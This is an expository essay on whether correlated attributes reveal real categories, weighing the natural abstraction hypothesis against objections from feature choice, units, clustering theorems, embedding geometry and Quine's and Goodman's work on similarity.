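# Natural abstractions: do correlated attributes reveal real categories, or only the way we measure?

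## The hypothesis and the objection to it

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about where concepts come from. It developed in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. But philosophers and psychologists have long asked the same underlying question, which the word "bird" can illustrate.

Tversky and Hemenway note in *Objects, Parts, and Categories* that an animal with a beak also tends to fly, have wings, eat worms and build nests. Rosch (1976) describes a world without structure, in which every attribute would occur equally often with every other, so that fur went with wings as often as feathers did. In that world, it would be reasonable to think that people create the divisions between things by naming them. Rosch argues that this isn't reasonable in our world, because creatures with feathers are more likely to have wings than creatures with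 fur.

Rosch's later chapter *Principles of Categorization* states the same fact more carefully. Wings go with feathers more than with fur, "given a knower who perceives" feathers, fur and wings. The objection to the natural abstraction hypothesis starts from that condition. Somebody had to pick out feathers and wings as worth noticing, and somebody had to decide that two animals with the same sort of wing are more alike than two animals of the same weight. With other attributes or another measure of similarity, the animals might fall into different groups, so the grouping may come from those choices rather than from the world. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, research on categorization still has to work out whether concepts reflect a structure that was already there or help to impose one.

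### What the hypothesis claims

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, firmly believes that correlated attributes reveal real categories. *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the post that set out his research project, splits the hypothesis into three parts.

He calls one of them abstractability. For most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. A water bottle contains more than 10²³ particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, plus a few more for the lid (Wentworth's example, from the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*). Noise erases everything else about the particles before it reaches anyone. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's programme by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, explains this with a mouse running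 from a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not how each hair on the cat moves, because noise wipes out the effects of those movements long before they could make a difference to the mouse.

Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds, built in different ways, learn roughly the same summaries. The reasoning is that the mouse, and nearly anything else the cat matters to, has to predict much the same things, and most ways of discarding information leave a mind unable to predict them. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people already use, such as trees and cars. The original post describes them as "exactly" those concepts. In later slides Wentworth writes "most human concepts" instead, which is easier to defend but also harder to refute, since a single odd human concept no longer counts against it.

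Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions. One could simulate a physical system in detail, compute what information reaches its distant parts, and check whether there is little of it and whether a person would recognise it. He regards convergence as more mathematical, a matter of proving which minds must learn which summaries, with experiments to find out which theorems are worth proving. But convergence is also partly an empirical question, because a theorem covers only the minds that meet its assumptions, and people or neural networks may not meet them. Wentworth acknowledged on the AXRP podcast that his mathematics did not yet address which minds the convergence claim covers.

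Jenner and colleagues also point out that the natural summaries must be clearly distinct from one another, with little in between. A gear has a rotation speed and a temperature. One mind could track the two separately, while others tracked any of endlessly many slightly different blends of them. If all the blends were equally good, two minds could both summarise the gear well and still share no concept. Wentworth accepts this requirement. Replying to comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he says that a tribe on the equator may have no concept of snow, but two people who do have one won't have slightly different versions of it. One commenter was not persuaded, and proposed separating a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique" one. The first, that good summaries exist, is easy to believe, but convergence requires the second, that there is only one good set of them.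 The success of science, which Wentworth cites in his favour, supports the first far better than the second.

Alignment researchers care about this because the things people want an AI system to look after are abstractions, such as trees and windows. Hardly anyone cares about fluctuations in quantum fields. A system that divided up the world differently might have no concept that matched an instruction about trees. If a system does share people's concepts, researchers can hope to find them inside the network and use them to state goals.

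### Objects as points in a space

Much of this discussion borrows a picture from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*. Each measurable attribute of a robin, such as its mass of 70 grams, is a feature. If each feature is treated as a dimension, the robin is a single point in a space with a great many dimensions. Mass and volume are correlated in robins, meaning that heavier robins usually have more volume, so the points for different robins lie roughly along a line in those two dimensions. Both numbers are still worth keeping because the points don't lie exactly on the line.

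Judging which points are near each other requires a distance measure, a rule that turns two lists of features into one number. Yudkowsky's example of coordinates is colour. If each colour is written as amounts of red, green and blue, then blue is 0:0:5, blue-green is 0:3:2 and red is 5:0:0. With ordinary straight-line distance, blue is about 4.2 from blue-green and about 7.1 from red, as most people would expect. But if an instrument registers only the green component of these same colours, blue and red both score 0 and become indistinguishable, while blue-green is 3 away from each.

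A cluster is a group of points closer to one another than to other points, and on Yudkowsky's account a word is a label for a cluster. This explains fairly well why definitions have exceptions. Defining birds as "feathered flying things" leaves out penguins, but the definition only has to direct the listener to the right cluster. Robins, sparrows and pigeons are near the center of that cluster, and penguins and ostriches are further out.

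But look at how the birds got their positions. Yudkowsky asks the reader to place them with a distance measure fitted as closely as possible to the similarity that people perceive. He then concludes that the structure in the world came first and the human category followed it. That may well be true, but this map can't be the evidence for it, because human judgements of similarity went into drawing it. (In fairness, he offers the map as a way of picturing how words work. It is later readers who are tempted to treat it as a proof.)

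Categories also let us describe how attributes vary together using fewer numbers, which the picture of points leaves out. In *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, Zack M. Davis describes a factory with a conveyor belt of objects. A camera system scores each object on two eight-point scales, one for blueness and one for how egg-shaped it is, and an expensive scanner detects whether it contains the metal vanadium. Nearly all the objects are either "bleggs", which score high on both scales and contain vanadium, or "rubes", which score low on both and contain none. A table with a probability for every combination needs 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 entries. If instead every object has a hidden type (blegg, rube or other, with probabilities 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04), and the type alone determines how likely each score and scanner result is, 57 entries are enough.

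The hidden type is a latent variable. Nobody observes it, and the model introduces it to explain how the observations hang together. Given the type, the features are conditionally independent: once someone knows that an object is a blegg, its shape is no further help in guessing its colour. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use a die of unknown bias to make the same point. Early rolls help to predict later ones only until somebody reveals the bias. (Their "natural latents" are latent variables that meet a further condition, strong enough to guarantee translation between two minds.)

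When an object's type is unknown, its shape is very informative. Davis gives the example of a black-and-white photograph of an object with an egg score of 7. The photograph raises the probability that the object is a blegg from 0.48 to 0.96, and the probability that it scores 5 or more for blueness from about a half to 0.975. The category "bird" works in roughly the same way, which is why a glimpse of a beak is good reason to expect feathers. But knowing that something is a bird does not make all its features independent, since among birds webbed feet still go with swimming.

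How much a category helps depends on how one measures uncertainty or error. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the amount removed by a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. A number drawn at random from 1 to 8 carries three bits of uncertainty. Learning whether the number is odd or even leaves two bits, and so does learning whether it is 1–4 or 5–8, so the two ways of sorting are equally good by this measure. Davis then scores them by squared error, the square of the gap between the best guess and the right answer. The average squared error starts at 5.25 and falls to 5 with the odd/even sorting and to 1.25 with the low/high sorting.

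So the compact category, low/high, has much lower error, but that is because squared error treats 4 and 5 as close together. If the same numbers are places in a queue, and a teacher splits the queue into two teams by taking every other child, then 3 and 7 are on the same team and 3 and 4 are not. Odd/even now predicts a child's team completely, and low/high is no help.

Davis grants the general point. The distance measure on the factory's objects "was our choice", and so was the space. Davis replies that once people have fixed what they want to predict, the data determine which categories will help them predict it, whatever they might wish. That seems right, and it rules out the idea that all groupings are equally good. But it doesn't establish the natural abstraction hypothesis, which requires minds with different purposes to arrive at the same categories.

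Wentworth's discussion of whales comes closer to supporting the hypothesis. He told AXRP that it is more useful to think of a whale as a fish when studying body shape, and as a mammal when studying metabolism or the genome. He doesn't count this as a failure, because clusters can overlap and a whale can sit at the edge of both. He thinks "mammal" has the better claim because it is useful for a much broader variety of purposes. If that is the standard, a natural category may depend on a choice of features so long as it holds up under a great many different choices, and people can check whether it does.

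### Agreement, its cause, and real kinds

Evidence in this area often supports a weaker claim than the people using it want. Showing that different minds share a concept does not show that the world is the reason they share it, and even if it is, the concept may not mark a real division.

Even plain agreement is hard to define. Wentworth and Lorell start from the problem, which they credit to the philosopher W. V. Quine, that two models can make identical predictions about everything observable yet have entirely different internal structures. Agreement about concepts therefore has to be agreement about internal structure. In a neural network, the natural place to look is the representation, the list of numbers by which the network encodes an input. Given a photograph of a robin, a layer of one network might produce a thousand numbers, while a second network produces a different list, perhaps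 of another length. A researcher who wants to compare the two has to choose a similarity score, so the earlier worry about distance applies here too. It also applies to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that increasingly capable models tend towards one shared representation of reality.

Wentworth and Lorell think minds agree on concepts by default, and their best-known evidence is how children learn words. Wentworth explained on AXRP that a million-bit image can take 2^1,000,000 forms, and a learner with no prior idea of which groupings are likely would need about that many labelled examples to learn which ones show an apple. Babies need only one or two, so they must start with a short list of candidate concepts. But that list could come from the structure of the world or from the brains and senses that all babies share, so Jenner and colleagues treat similarity between humans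 as only weak evidence about minds in general.

Observers can also share a concept for reasons other than its being a real category. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that many cultures arrived at something like "water" with no shared schooling. This rules out schooling as the explanation, but the cultures may have converged because everyone needs to drink. AI systems may converge because they learn from people. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that training a network on photographs with English captions rewards it for learning English-language concepts, whether or not those concepts match categories in the world.

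A natural kind is a category that reflects a division in the world and so supports reliable predictions about its members. Gold is a common example because every sample melts at the same temperature, whereas "things in this drawer" supports hardly any predictions. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) says only that people *assume* such categories follow nature rather than human interests. Philosophers disagree about what makes a category a natural kind, but the natural abstraction hypothesis does not depend on the answer. Jenner and colleagues expect "car" to be as natural an abstraction as "tree", though it is disputed whether anything manufactured can be a natural kind. Agreement between machines also does not guarantee a concept that people have. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that two networks trained separately could learn the same distinction and humans might still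 have no adequate description of it.

Observers can also agree because of something real and still be wrong about what is there. Greek astronomers for a time had one name for the morning star and another for the evening star, a case that *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* also discusses. They agreed with one another because they all saw a bright light before sunrise and a bright light after sunset, but both lights were Venus. Anyone who records only the hour and direction will keep finding two objects, and needs a record of the planet's path to see that they are the same one.

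## How the choice of features and distances changes the clusters

The choice of units can determine which animals are grouped together. In a set of four birds, two have wings 10 cm long and two have wings 14 cm long. In each pair, one bird weighs 30 grams and the other weighs 60. If we plot wing length in centimeters horizontally and mass in tens of grams vertically, the birds sit at the corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 3 units high.

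K-means, a standard clustering method, looks for the split with the least squared error, which is the sum of the squared distances from each point to its group's average position. If the birds with equal wings go together, the two birds in each group are 3 apart, so each is 1.5 from their midpoint and the total error is 4 × 1.5² = 9. If the birds of equal mass go together, each is 2 from the midpoint and the total is 4 × 2² = 16. Pairing the birds diagonally gives 25, and leaving one bird by itself gives about 16.7. K-means therefore groups the birds by wing length.

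Suppose somebody records the same masses in units of five grams, so that the rectangle becomes 6 high instead of 3. Grouping by wing length now has an error of 36, while grouping by mass still has an error of 16. The change of units alone therefore makes the method sort the birds into light and heavy.

The obvious remedy is to standardise, which means dividing each feature by its own spread so that the units cancel. Here that turns the rectangle into a square, so the two groupings tie. Standardising is itself a choice to count a typical difference in wing length as much as a typical difference in mass. It also doesn't settle which features to record. If the researcher with the five-gram units also measured the other wing and the tail, and both differed by the same 4 cm, the error of grouping by mass would rise from 16 to 48. Grouping by wing length would then have the smaller error, 36, so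 the clusters would again be long-winged and short-winged birds. Standardising wouldn't prevent this, since three features that track the wings outweigh one that tracks mass.

But the example is somewhat contrived. Every combination of wing length and mass occurs exactly once, so the two features are uncorrelated, as in a small version of Rosch's world without structure. The clusters depend on the units because nothing in the data favors one grouping over the other. Suppose instead that two birds are short-winged and light, and the other two are long-winged and heavy. Grouping them that way gives an error of 0 in any units.

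The same reasoning covers less perfect cases. Total squared error is the sum of the squared errors on each feature, and changing a feature's unit only multiplies that feature's term by a constant. So if a grouping has the lowest error on every feature, it has the lowest total error whatever the units. Separating birds from other animals plausibly passes this test on beaks, feathers and wings. If a grouping does well on some features and badly on others, whether it has the lowest total error depends on how much weight each feature gets.

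### Gaps that an instrument creates

Units stretch a whole scale evenly. Many instruments stretch it unevenly, and this can produce clusters from nothing.

Suppose the temperatures of a collection of objects are spread evenly from 0 to 100 degrees, but the thermometer works only between 45 and 55. It reads 45 for anything colder and 55 for anything hotter, so 45% of the objects get the lowest reading, 45% get the highest, and 10% fall in between. A plot of the readings would show two large groups and a few intermediate cases, and someone looking at it might well conclude that there are cold objects and hot objects.

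The thermometer loses information, but that loss isn't what creates the clusters. Suppose a quantity x is spread evenly from −6 to 6 and an instrument reads y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a smooth curve that flattens near 0 and 1. Each value of x gives a different reading, so with perfect precision one could recover x from y. Yet about 32% of the objects fall in the bottom tenth of the scale, another 32% in the top tenth, and only about 3% in the middle tenth, between 0.45 and 0.55. Readings cluster near the ends because a small step in y there covers a long stretch of x, which makes their density proportional to 1/(y(1 − y)).

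Rescaling can also remove a gap. If a feature's values form two humps with a gap between them, replacing each value with its percentile spreads the objects out evenly. So a gap in a single feature is evidence of two kinds of object only if there is some reason to trust the scale.

### What a change of scale leaves alone

Correlation in a broad sense holds up much better than distance does. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For each pair of values x and y, one takes the probability that they occur together, p(x, y), and compares it with the probability they would have if they were unrelated, p(x)p(y). The mutual information is the average of the logarithm of that ratio:

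I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The values enter this sum only as labels for the probabilities. If we re-express each variable so that no two old values share a new one, every probability stays the same, and so does the sum. For smooth continuous quantities, stretching the scale of x divides the densities p(x, y) and p(x) by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

In the original rectangle, each bird has probability 1/4, the product of the probabilities of its wing length and its mass (1/2 × 1/2), so the two features share 0 bits of information. When the two short-winged birds are also the light ones, each combination that occurs has probability 1/2, twice the 1/4 expected if the features were independent, so they share log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Both values are the same in grams, in ounces and on the flattened scale above.

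The same argument works if we hold another variable fixed. If a hidden type makes an object's colour and shape independent of each other, as in Davis's factory, it still does so after someone changes the scale for colour. This helps the natural abstraction hypothesis because Wentworth and Lorell state their conditions in terms of probability rather than distance, so an objection that relies only on units or stretched scales doesn't affect those conditions.

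An instrument that is not one-to-one, like the broken thermometer, can reduce mutual information or remove it altogether. A more serious limit is that the protection covers only changes to each variable separately, not changes that mix variables.

We can score each of the uncorrelated birds 0 or 1 for wing length and 0 or 1 for mass. Someone else might prefer to record "size", the sum of the two scores, and "build", mass minus wing length. Size and build together determine both original scores, so no information is lost. But a bird of size 1 always has a build of 1 or −1, and a bird of size 0 or 2 always has a build of 0. Size and build therefore share 1 bit of information, although wing length and mass share none. So although mutual information doesn't depend on the units, it does depend on which variables we choose.

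### Counting every possible property

Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem rules out measuring similarity by counting all the properties two objects share, so we can't avoid choosing among properties. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats the theorem and Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue" emeralds as two cases of the same logical point.

The proof counts the properties that two objects share. It treats a property (logicians say "predicate") as the set of objects that have it. Each of n objects is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2ⁿ possible predicates. A predicate shared by two given objects must include both, but each of the other n − 2 objects can be in or out, so the two objects share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates. That number is the same for every pair, so all pairs are equally similar.

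With three objects, say two swans and a duckling, there are eight predicates. One applies to nothing and three apply to a single bird each, so no two birds share any of those four. The two swans share two predicates, "is a swan" and "is one of these three birds". The first swan and the duckling also share two, "is the first swan or the duckling" and "is one of these three birds". The second swan and the duckling share two as well.

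Someone who objects that "is the first swan or the duckling" isn't a proper property is in effect giving it less weight than "is a swan". Suppose the similarity of two birds is the total weight of the predicates they share. All three pairs share "is one of these three birds", so that predicate can't separate them. The swans are the most similar pair only if "is a swan" has more weight than either of the predicates that join one swan to the duckling. With three objects, then, choosing the weights amounts to ranking the pairs by similarity.

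A useful weighting has to come from somewhere else, and Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, proposes basing it on the length of computer programs. Each program that picks out a set of objects gets a weight of e^(−β × length), so predicates with short descriptions dominate. β sets how strongly length counts. When β is very large, only the shortest program matters. As β falls towards zero, length stops mattering and all objects become equally similar again, as in Watanabe's theorem.

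Preferring features with shorter descriptions is a reasonable way to favour "white" over a list of unrelated birds. But length depends on the programming language, and some language could have a very short word for "the first swan or the duckling". For any two general-purpose languages, the shortest lengths can differ by at most a fixed amount. That amount matters little when descriptions are long, but with only three birds it could change which feature has the shorter description.

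The theorem shows that a mind with no preferences among predicates could not classify anything. It doesn't prove that all classification is arbitrary, though people often read it that way. Any real mind has preferences, if only because its senses respond to some differences and not to others. The convergence claim requires very different minds to have roughly the same preferences, and counting subsets can't establish whether they do.

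### Choosing a method once the distances are fixed

Suppose everyone agrees on the features, the units and the distance measure. They may still disagree about the clusters. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered any method that takes a table of distances between points and returns a grouping, and asked for three properties:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the clusters unchanged.
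- Richness: for every possible grouping of the points, some table of distances leads the method to return it.
- Consistency: if distances within clusters shrink or stay the same, and distances between clusters grow or stay the same, the method returns the same clusters.

No method has all three of these properties, though each sounds harmless. By richness, some table of distances, Apart, makes the method put every point in its own cluster, and another, Together, makes it put all the points in one cluster. If we multiply every distance in Apart by a small enough number, each becomes smaller than the matching distance in Together, and by scale invariance every point is still in its own cluster. We can then lengthen the distances until they equal those in Together. Consistency allows this because every pair of points is in different clusters, and it requires the points to stay in separate clusters.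 But the table is now Together, for which the method puts all the points in one cluster, so we have a contradiction.

With single linkage, a method that keeps joining the two nearest groups, the trade-off depends on when the joining stops. Stopping at a fixed number of clusters violates richness, stopping at a fixed distance violates scale invariance, and stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance in the table violates consistency.

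Ackerman and Ben-David reply in *Measures of Clustering Quality* that Kleinberg's consistency requirement is too strong. If six tight clusters form three neighbouring pairs and the pairs are then moved far apart, the six clusters are as good as before, but three large clusters are now a better description. Under Kleinberg's requirement, a method that found the original six must still return them.

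Ackerman and Ben-David therefore study measures that score a given grouping instead of methods that choose one. Consistency then requires only that such a change not worsen the grouping's score, even if another grouping improves more. They prove that the three requirements are compatible in this form, using a measure they call Relative Margin. To calculate it, one picks a representative from each cluster, divides every other point's distance to the nearest representative by its distance to the second nearest, and averages the results. The score is the lowest average over all choices of representatives, and lower scores are better.

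The reply makes a convincing case that Kleinberg's theorem shouldn't be read as a proof that clusters are unreal, but it does less to resolve the problem of units. In the original four-bird rectangle, Relative Margin, where lower is better, gives 0.6 to grouping by wing length and 0.75 to grouping by mass. Measuring mass in five-gram units changes the scores to about 0.67 and 0.55, so grouping by mass wins. Scale invariance doesn't prevent this because it only covers multiplying every distance by the same number, and doubling one feature changes some distances more than others. Several quite different measures also meet the requirements, including Weakest Link, which is based on chains of neighbouring points, and the requirements don't determine which one to use.

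### When nobody chose the units

Unlike the wings and masses of the four birds, the features in a trained model are learned numbers, often with no obvious meaning, and no one has chosen units for them.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a single item, such as a film or a word. People usually compare two embeddings by treating them as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them. To calculate it, they multiply the matching entries, add up the results (the dot product), and divide by the lengths of both arrows. This cosine similarity is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows in opposite directions.

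Suppose a recommender system represents a user as (2, 1) and two films as (1, 1) and (1, −1), and predicts how much the user will like a film from the dot product. The predictions are 3 and 1, and the cosine similarity of the films is 0. Now multiply the user's second number by 10 and divide each film's second number by 10. The user becomes (2, 10) and the films become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the films' cosine similarity is now 0.98. Doing the same to the first number instead gives −0.98. We therefore can't determine from the system's predictions whether the films are nearly identical or nearly opposite.

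Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked out when training leaves the scale of each learned dimension undetermined. Their data form a table X with a row for each user and a column for each item, and the model approximates X by XABᵀ. The rows of B are the item embeddings and the rows of XA are the user embeddings. For any diagonal matrix D with non-zero diagonal entries, (AD)(D⁻¹Bᵀ) = ABᵀ, so the learned dimensions can be rescaled without changing the predictions.

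Training also includes a penalty on large numbers, and the penalty decides whether D matters. Steck and colleagues compared two common versions:

- Product penalty: minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
- Separate penalties: minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries, and λ sets the penalty's strength. With the product penalty, A and B appear only as ABᵀ, so D cancels and all scalings are equally good.

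With separate penalties, the rescaling doesn't cancel. For one learned dimension, let u be the length of the column of user numbers and v the length of the column of item numbers. Rescaling by d changes their contribution to the penalty to d²u² + v²/d². The product of these two terms is fixed, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which determines d. One can still rotate all the embeddings together, but this doesn't change the angles between them.

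When a model trained with the product penalty has as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted choice of D makes the cosine similarity of every two different items exactly 0, so each item is similar only to itself. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, and trained models with 50 dimensions. With the product penalty, three fairly ordinary choices of scale gave very different patterns of similarity between the items. Separate penalties gave a single pattern, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether it is the best one. Engineers cannot simply drop the product penalty, because earlier experiments had found that models trained with it predict unseen data better.

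Steck and colleagues don't blame cosine similarity itself, and one of their remedies is to train the model on it from the start. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) develops this remedy. If training forces every item embedding to have length 1, most rescalings are ruled out because they would change those lengths. Setting the lengths to 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scaling has already changed the angles.

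Bouhsine claims to prove that the rule excludes every rescaling except the trivial one, but overlooks that a stretch in one dimension can cancel a squeeze in another. The two films above are a counterexample. Shortened to length 1, they are about (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), with a cosine similarity of 0. Stretching the first dimension and squeezing the second moves them to about (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1 but have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A third film at (1, 0) would rule out this rescaling, because any stretch of the first dimension would change that film's length. Bouhsine's conclusion should therefore still hold for almost any large and varied catalogue.

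These results are for simple linear models. Steck and colleagues expected deep networks to have similar or worse problems but did not demonstrate it. Later work on a family of models that includes language models suggests their concern was justified. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) and *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) both build on the result that if two such networks have identical outputs, and the possible outputs are diverse enough, their final representations are the same up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can stretch, squeeze and shear the representations, so it can change them in more ways than D can.

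Networks with nearly identical outputs can have very dissimilar representations, but this depends on how the distance between outputs is measured. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* finds that it can happen when the output probabilities are close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, but not when they are close under an alternative distance that the paper introduces.

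*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends that researchers prioritize quantities that no invertible linear map can change. One example is the mutual information between a whole representation and something outside the network, such as the species in a photograph.

Still, cosine similarity often works. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) suggests this is because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, often pushes language models towards a geometry in which ordinary angles track meaning, although the training objective doesn't require it. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple check of whether cosine similarity is reliable for a particular text model. A high cosine similarity can be good evidence that a model treats two things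 alike, but only if somebody has checked that the model's geometry supports that conclusion.

### True clusters for a stated aim

The statistician Christian Hennig argues in *What are the true clusters?* (2015) that even if some choice is always involved, researchers can speak of true clusters once they have said what the clusters are for.

The right way to cluster a ball of points surrounded by a ring of other points depends on the aim. If the aim is to find a few central points that stand in well for all the others, the ring is a poor cluster, because the largest distances in the picture are between points on its opposite sides. The split that k-means finds is right for this aim, although textbooks often use this picture to show that k-means "fails" because it doesn't separate the ball from the ring. A measure like Weakest Link would separate them easily, since neighbouring points on the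 ring are close together.

More data wouldn't settle such a disagreement, because two researchers could know a distribution perfectly and still find different clusters in it. Hennig describes a distribution built from five overlapping bell-shaped components. It has only four peaks, and a suitable cutoff leaves three regions of high density. Splitting it into five groups by least squared error produces groups that don't match the five components.

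The choice of features also depends on the aim. Grouping students by their science marks, humanities marks or social backgrounds may give different results, and Hennig points out that no automatic procedure can decide which of these a researcher should care about.

The result still depends on the data as well as the researcher's choices. Hennig borrows from the philosopher Hasok Chang the idea that reality is whatever isn't subject to one's will, and a researcher's plans can fail in several ways. The groups may not reappear in a new sample. A real distinction, such as the one between men and women, may make no difference to the answers in an attitude survey. Hennig also reports from his work as an adviser that researchers often discover what they wanted only after a method has given them something else, such as many tiny, unusable clusters. They may then change the method, but they normally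 need fresh data to convince anyone of the new result. They should also choose variables that bear on the question, not because those variables produce the clusters they hoped for.

Hennig thinks the word "natural" is unhelpful if it gives one classification special authority. This conflicts with the natural abstraction hypothesis, but perhaps less than it seems to. He accepts that some categories feel impossible to escape, and although his argument shows that a clustering needs an aim, different aims lead to different clusters only in some cases. Someone who studies flight has a reason to group the four birds in the rectangle by wing length, and someone who studies how much they eat has a reason to group them by mass. But neither grouping helps predict the other feature, whatever the aim.

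## Philosophical arguments about whether similarity is objective

Hennig asks researchers to choose features that suit their aim, but people start grouping things long before they choose features deliberately. A child who burns a hand on one stove and then avoids another is treating the two stoves as alike. This is induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Quine (1969) argued in *Natural Kinds* that induction always relies on a standard of similarity, and asked where ours comes from and why it works so well.

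He begins with two puzzles. In Carl Hempel's, a black raven is some evidence that all ravens are black. "All non-black things are non-ravens" is logically the same claim, so a green leaf, which is neither black nor a raven, ought to be evidence for it too. The other puzzle is Nelson Goodman's. Pick a future time t, and call a thing "grue" if somebody examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. The same record therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the two disagree about every emerald that people first examine after t. (No emerald has to change colour. The ones that come out of the ground later would just have to be blue.)

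Quine answers both puzzles by saying that the "projectible" predicates, those for which observed cases are a good guide to unobserved ones, are the predicates whose instances are similar enough to form a kind. Non-ravens, which include leaves, teapots and planets, don't form a kind as ravens do. We expect the next emerald to be green rather than blue because two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, even if the green one and the blue one are both grue.

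How good this answer is depends on the standard of similarity behind it. Quine thinks that part of this standard must be inborn, though experience can adjust it. An animal that gets food for responding to a red circle will later respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. If every stimulus seemed equally similar to every other, the animal could never form a habit, because it couldn't recognize when a situation had come up again.

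The remaining question is why predictions based on an inborn standard should beat "random or coin-tossing chances" (Quine, quoted in Massimi 2014, *Natural Kinds and Naturalised Kantianism*). Quine's answer is natural selection. Animals whose sense of similarity led them to expect the wrong things tended to die before they had offspring. Quine knows that he is using a scientific theory, itself a product of induction, to explain why induction works, and he accepts this because he doesn't think philosophy has a firmer starting point than science. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain our success, but it doesn't answer someone who doubts that induction will go on working. Sankey, in *Induction and Natural Kinds Revisited*, tries to answer that doubt by arguing that induction is reliable because the world contains natural kinds.

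"Color is king in our innate quality space," Quine writes, but colour matters little in physics. According to Khalidi's *Naturalizing Kinds*, Quine expected each science to replace our inborn standard of similarity with its own. Chemists would compare samples by their molecules, and biologists would compare organisms by their ancestors or, better, their genes. Once scientists in a field can say exactly what two samples have in common, they no longer need a general notion of similarity, and Quine thought they would no longer need natural kinds either.

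Khalidi accepts the first half of this and rejects the second. If chemists sort samples by their molecules and the groups support good predictions, those groups seem to be exactly what people meant by natural kinds. He uses "vertebrate" as an example of how science improves a category. Biologists introduced the term for animals with a spinal column, then came to think that common descent mattered more, and now include some animals without a spinal column. Khalidi takes their willingness to revise the category as a sign that they are discovering it rather than inventing it, though he admits that people can also revise categories to fit their prejudices.

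### How far natural selection reaches

Natural selection can only test a standard of similarity when mistakes affect survival or reproduction. Suppose the t in the definition of "grue" is the year 2100. Animals that expected emeralds, leaves and unripe fruit to be grue would have survived and reproduced exactly as well so far as animals that expected them to be green. So past survival cannot by itself explain why we were right to project "green".

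Quine's defenders can reasonably reply that selection acts on bodies as well as on predictions. An eye can respond to wavelength without tracking the date, whereas an animal that grouped things as grue would need some way to track the date and a reason to switch at t. Simple eyes also take fewer resources to build. But this reply explains only why animals like us project "green", and doesn't show that emeralds will stay green.

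Selection also favors groupings that help an animal survive, and these are not necessarily the correct ones. A hawk that avoids every snake with red, yellow and black bands will avoid venomous coral snakes, along with harmless snakes that have similar bands. This grouping serves the hawk well, but it lumps together species with different venom and different ancestors. *On Two Underappreciated Motifs of Quine's Naturalism* (Hubálek, 2025) argues that organisms cope with their surroundings without necessarily copying the structure of those surroundings. Hawks and beetles have different needs, so the evolutionary argument gives us reason to expect them to share a category only where those needs overlap.

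The evolutionary argument doesn't extend beyond everyday life. Our ancestors' survival didn't depend on telling electrons from protons, so natural selection can't have given us a sense of which particles are alike. Yet physicists predict the behavior of particles extremely well. Quine says that they reached their standards of similarity by trial and error, starting from the inborn one. Massimi thinks this leaves out the hard part, which is explaining how an animal's habits could have developed into theoretical standards that work so far outside everyday life.

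Realists answer that the world has a causal structure and that science gradually finds it. Massimi objects that more than one causal structure may produce the same cluster of properties, so our success in using the cluster isn't enough to identify which one is there. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to know the underlying structure, but a weaker one to the claim that the cluster itself is real. Massimi accepts that some clusters of properties show up in reliable data regardless of anyone's concepts.

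Quine wavered on whether similarity is objective. Hubálek quotes a note in which Quine writes, "Relative similarity is what is objective; not natural kinds." On that view, a robin may objectively be more like a sparrow than a trout, even though we created the category "bird". But later in the same note, Quine describes similarity as something we project onto the world from our associations, which is hard to reconcile with its being objective.

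### Goodman's case against similarity

The obvious objection to "grue" is that its definition mentions a time, while the definition of "green" doesn't. Goodman replies by introducing "bleen", which applies to things that are examined before t and are blue, and to things that are not examined before t and are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen", so in that person's language "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a time.

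This is the same kind of change as recording birds by size and build instead of wing length and mass. Anyone who knows when an emerald was first examined can translate between the two vocabularies without losing information. Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better "entrenched" because people have made many successful predictions with it and none with "grue". But a community that had always said "grue" would have an equally good record before t, so entrenchment can't explain why our habit is better.

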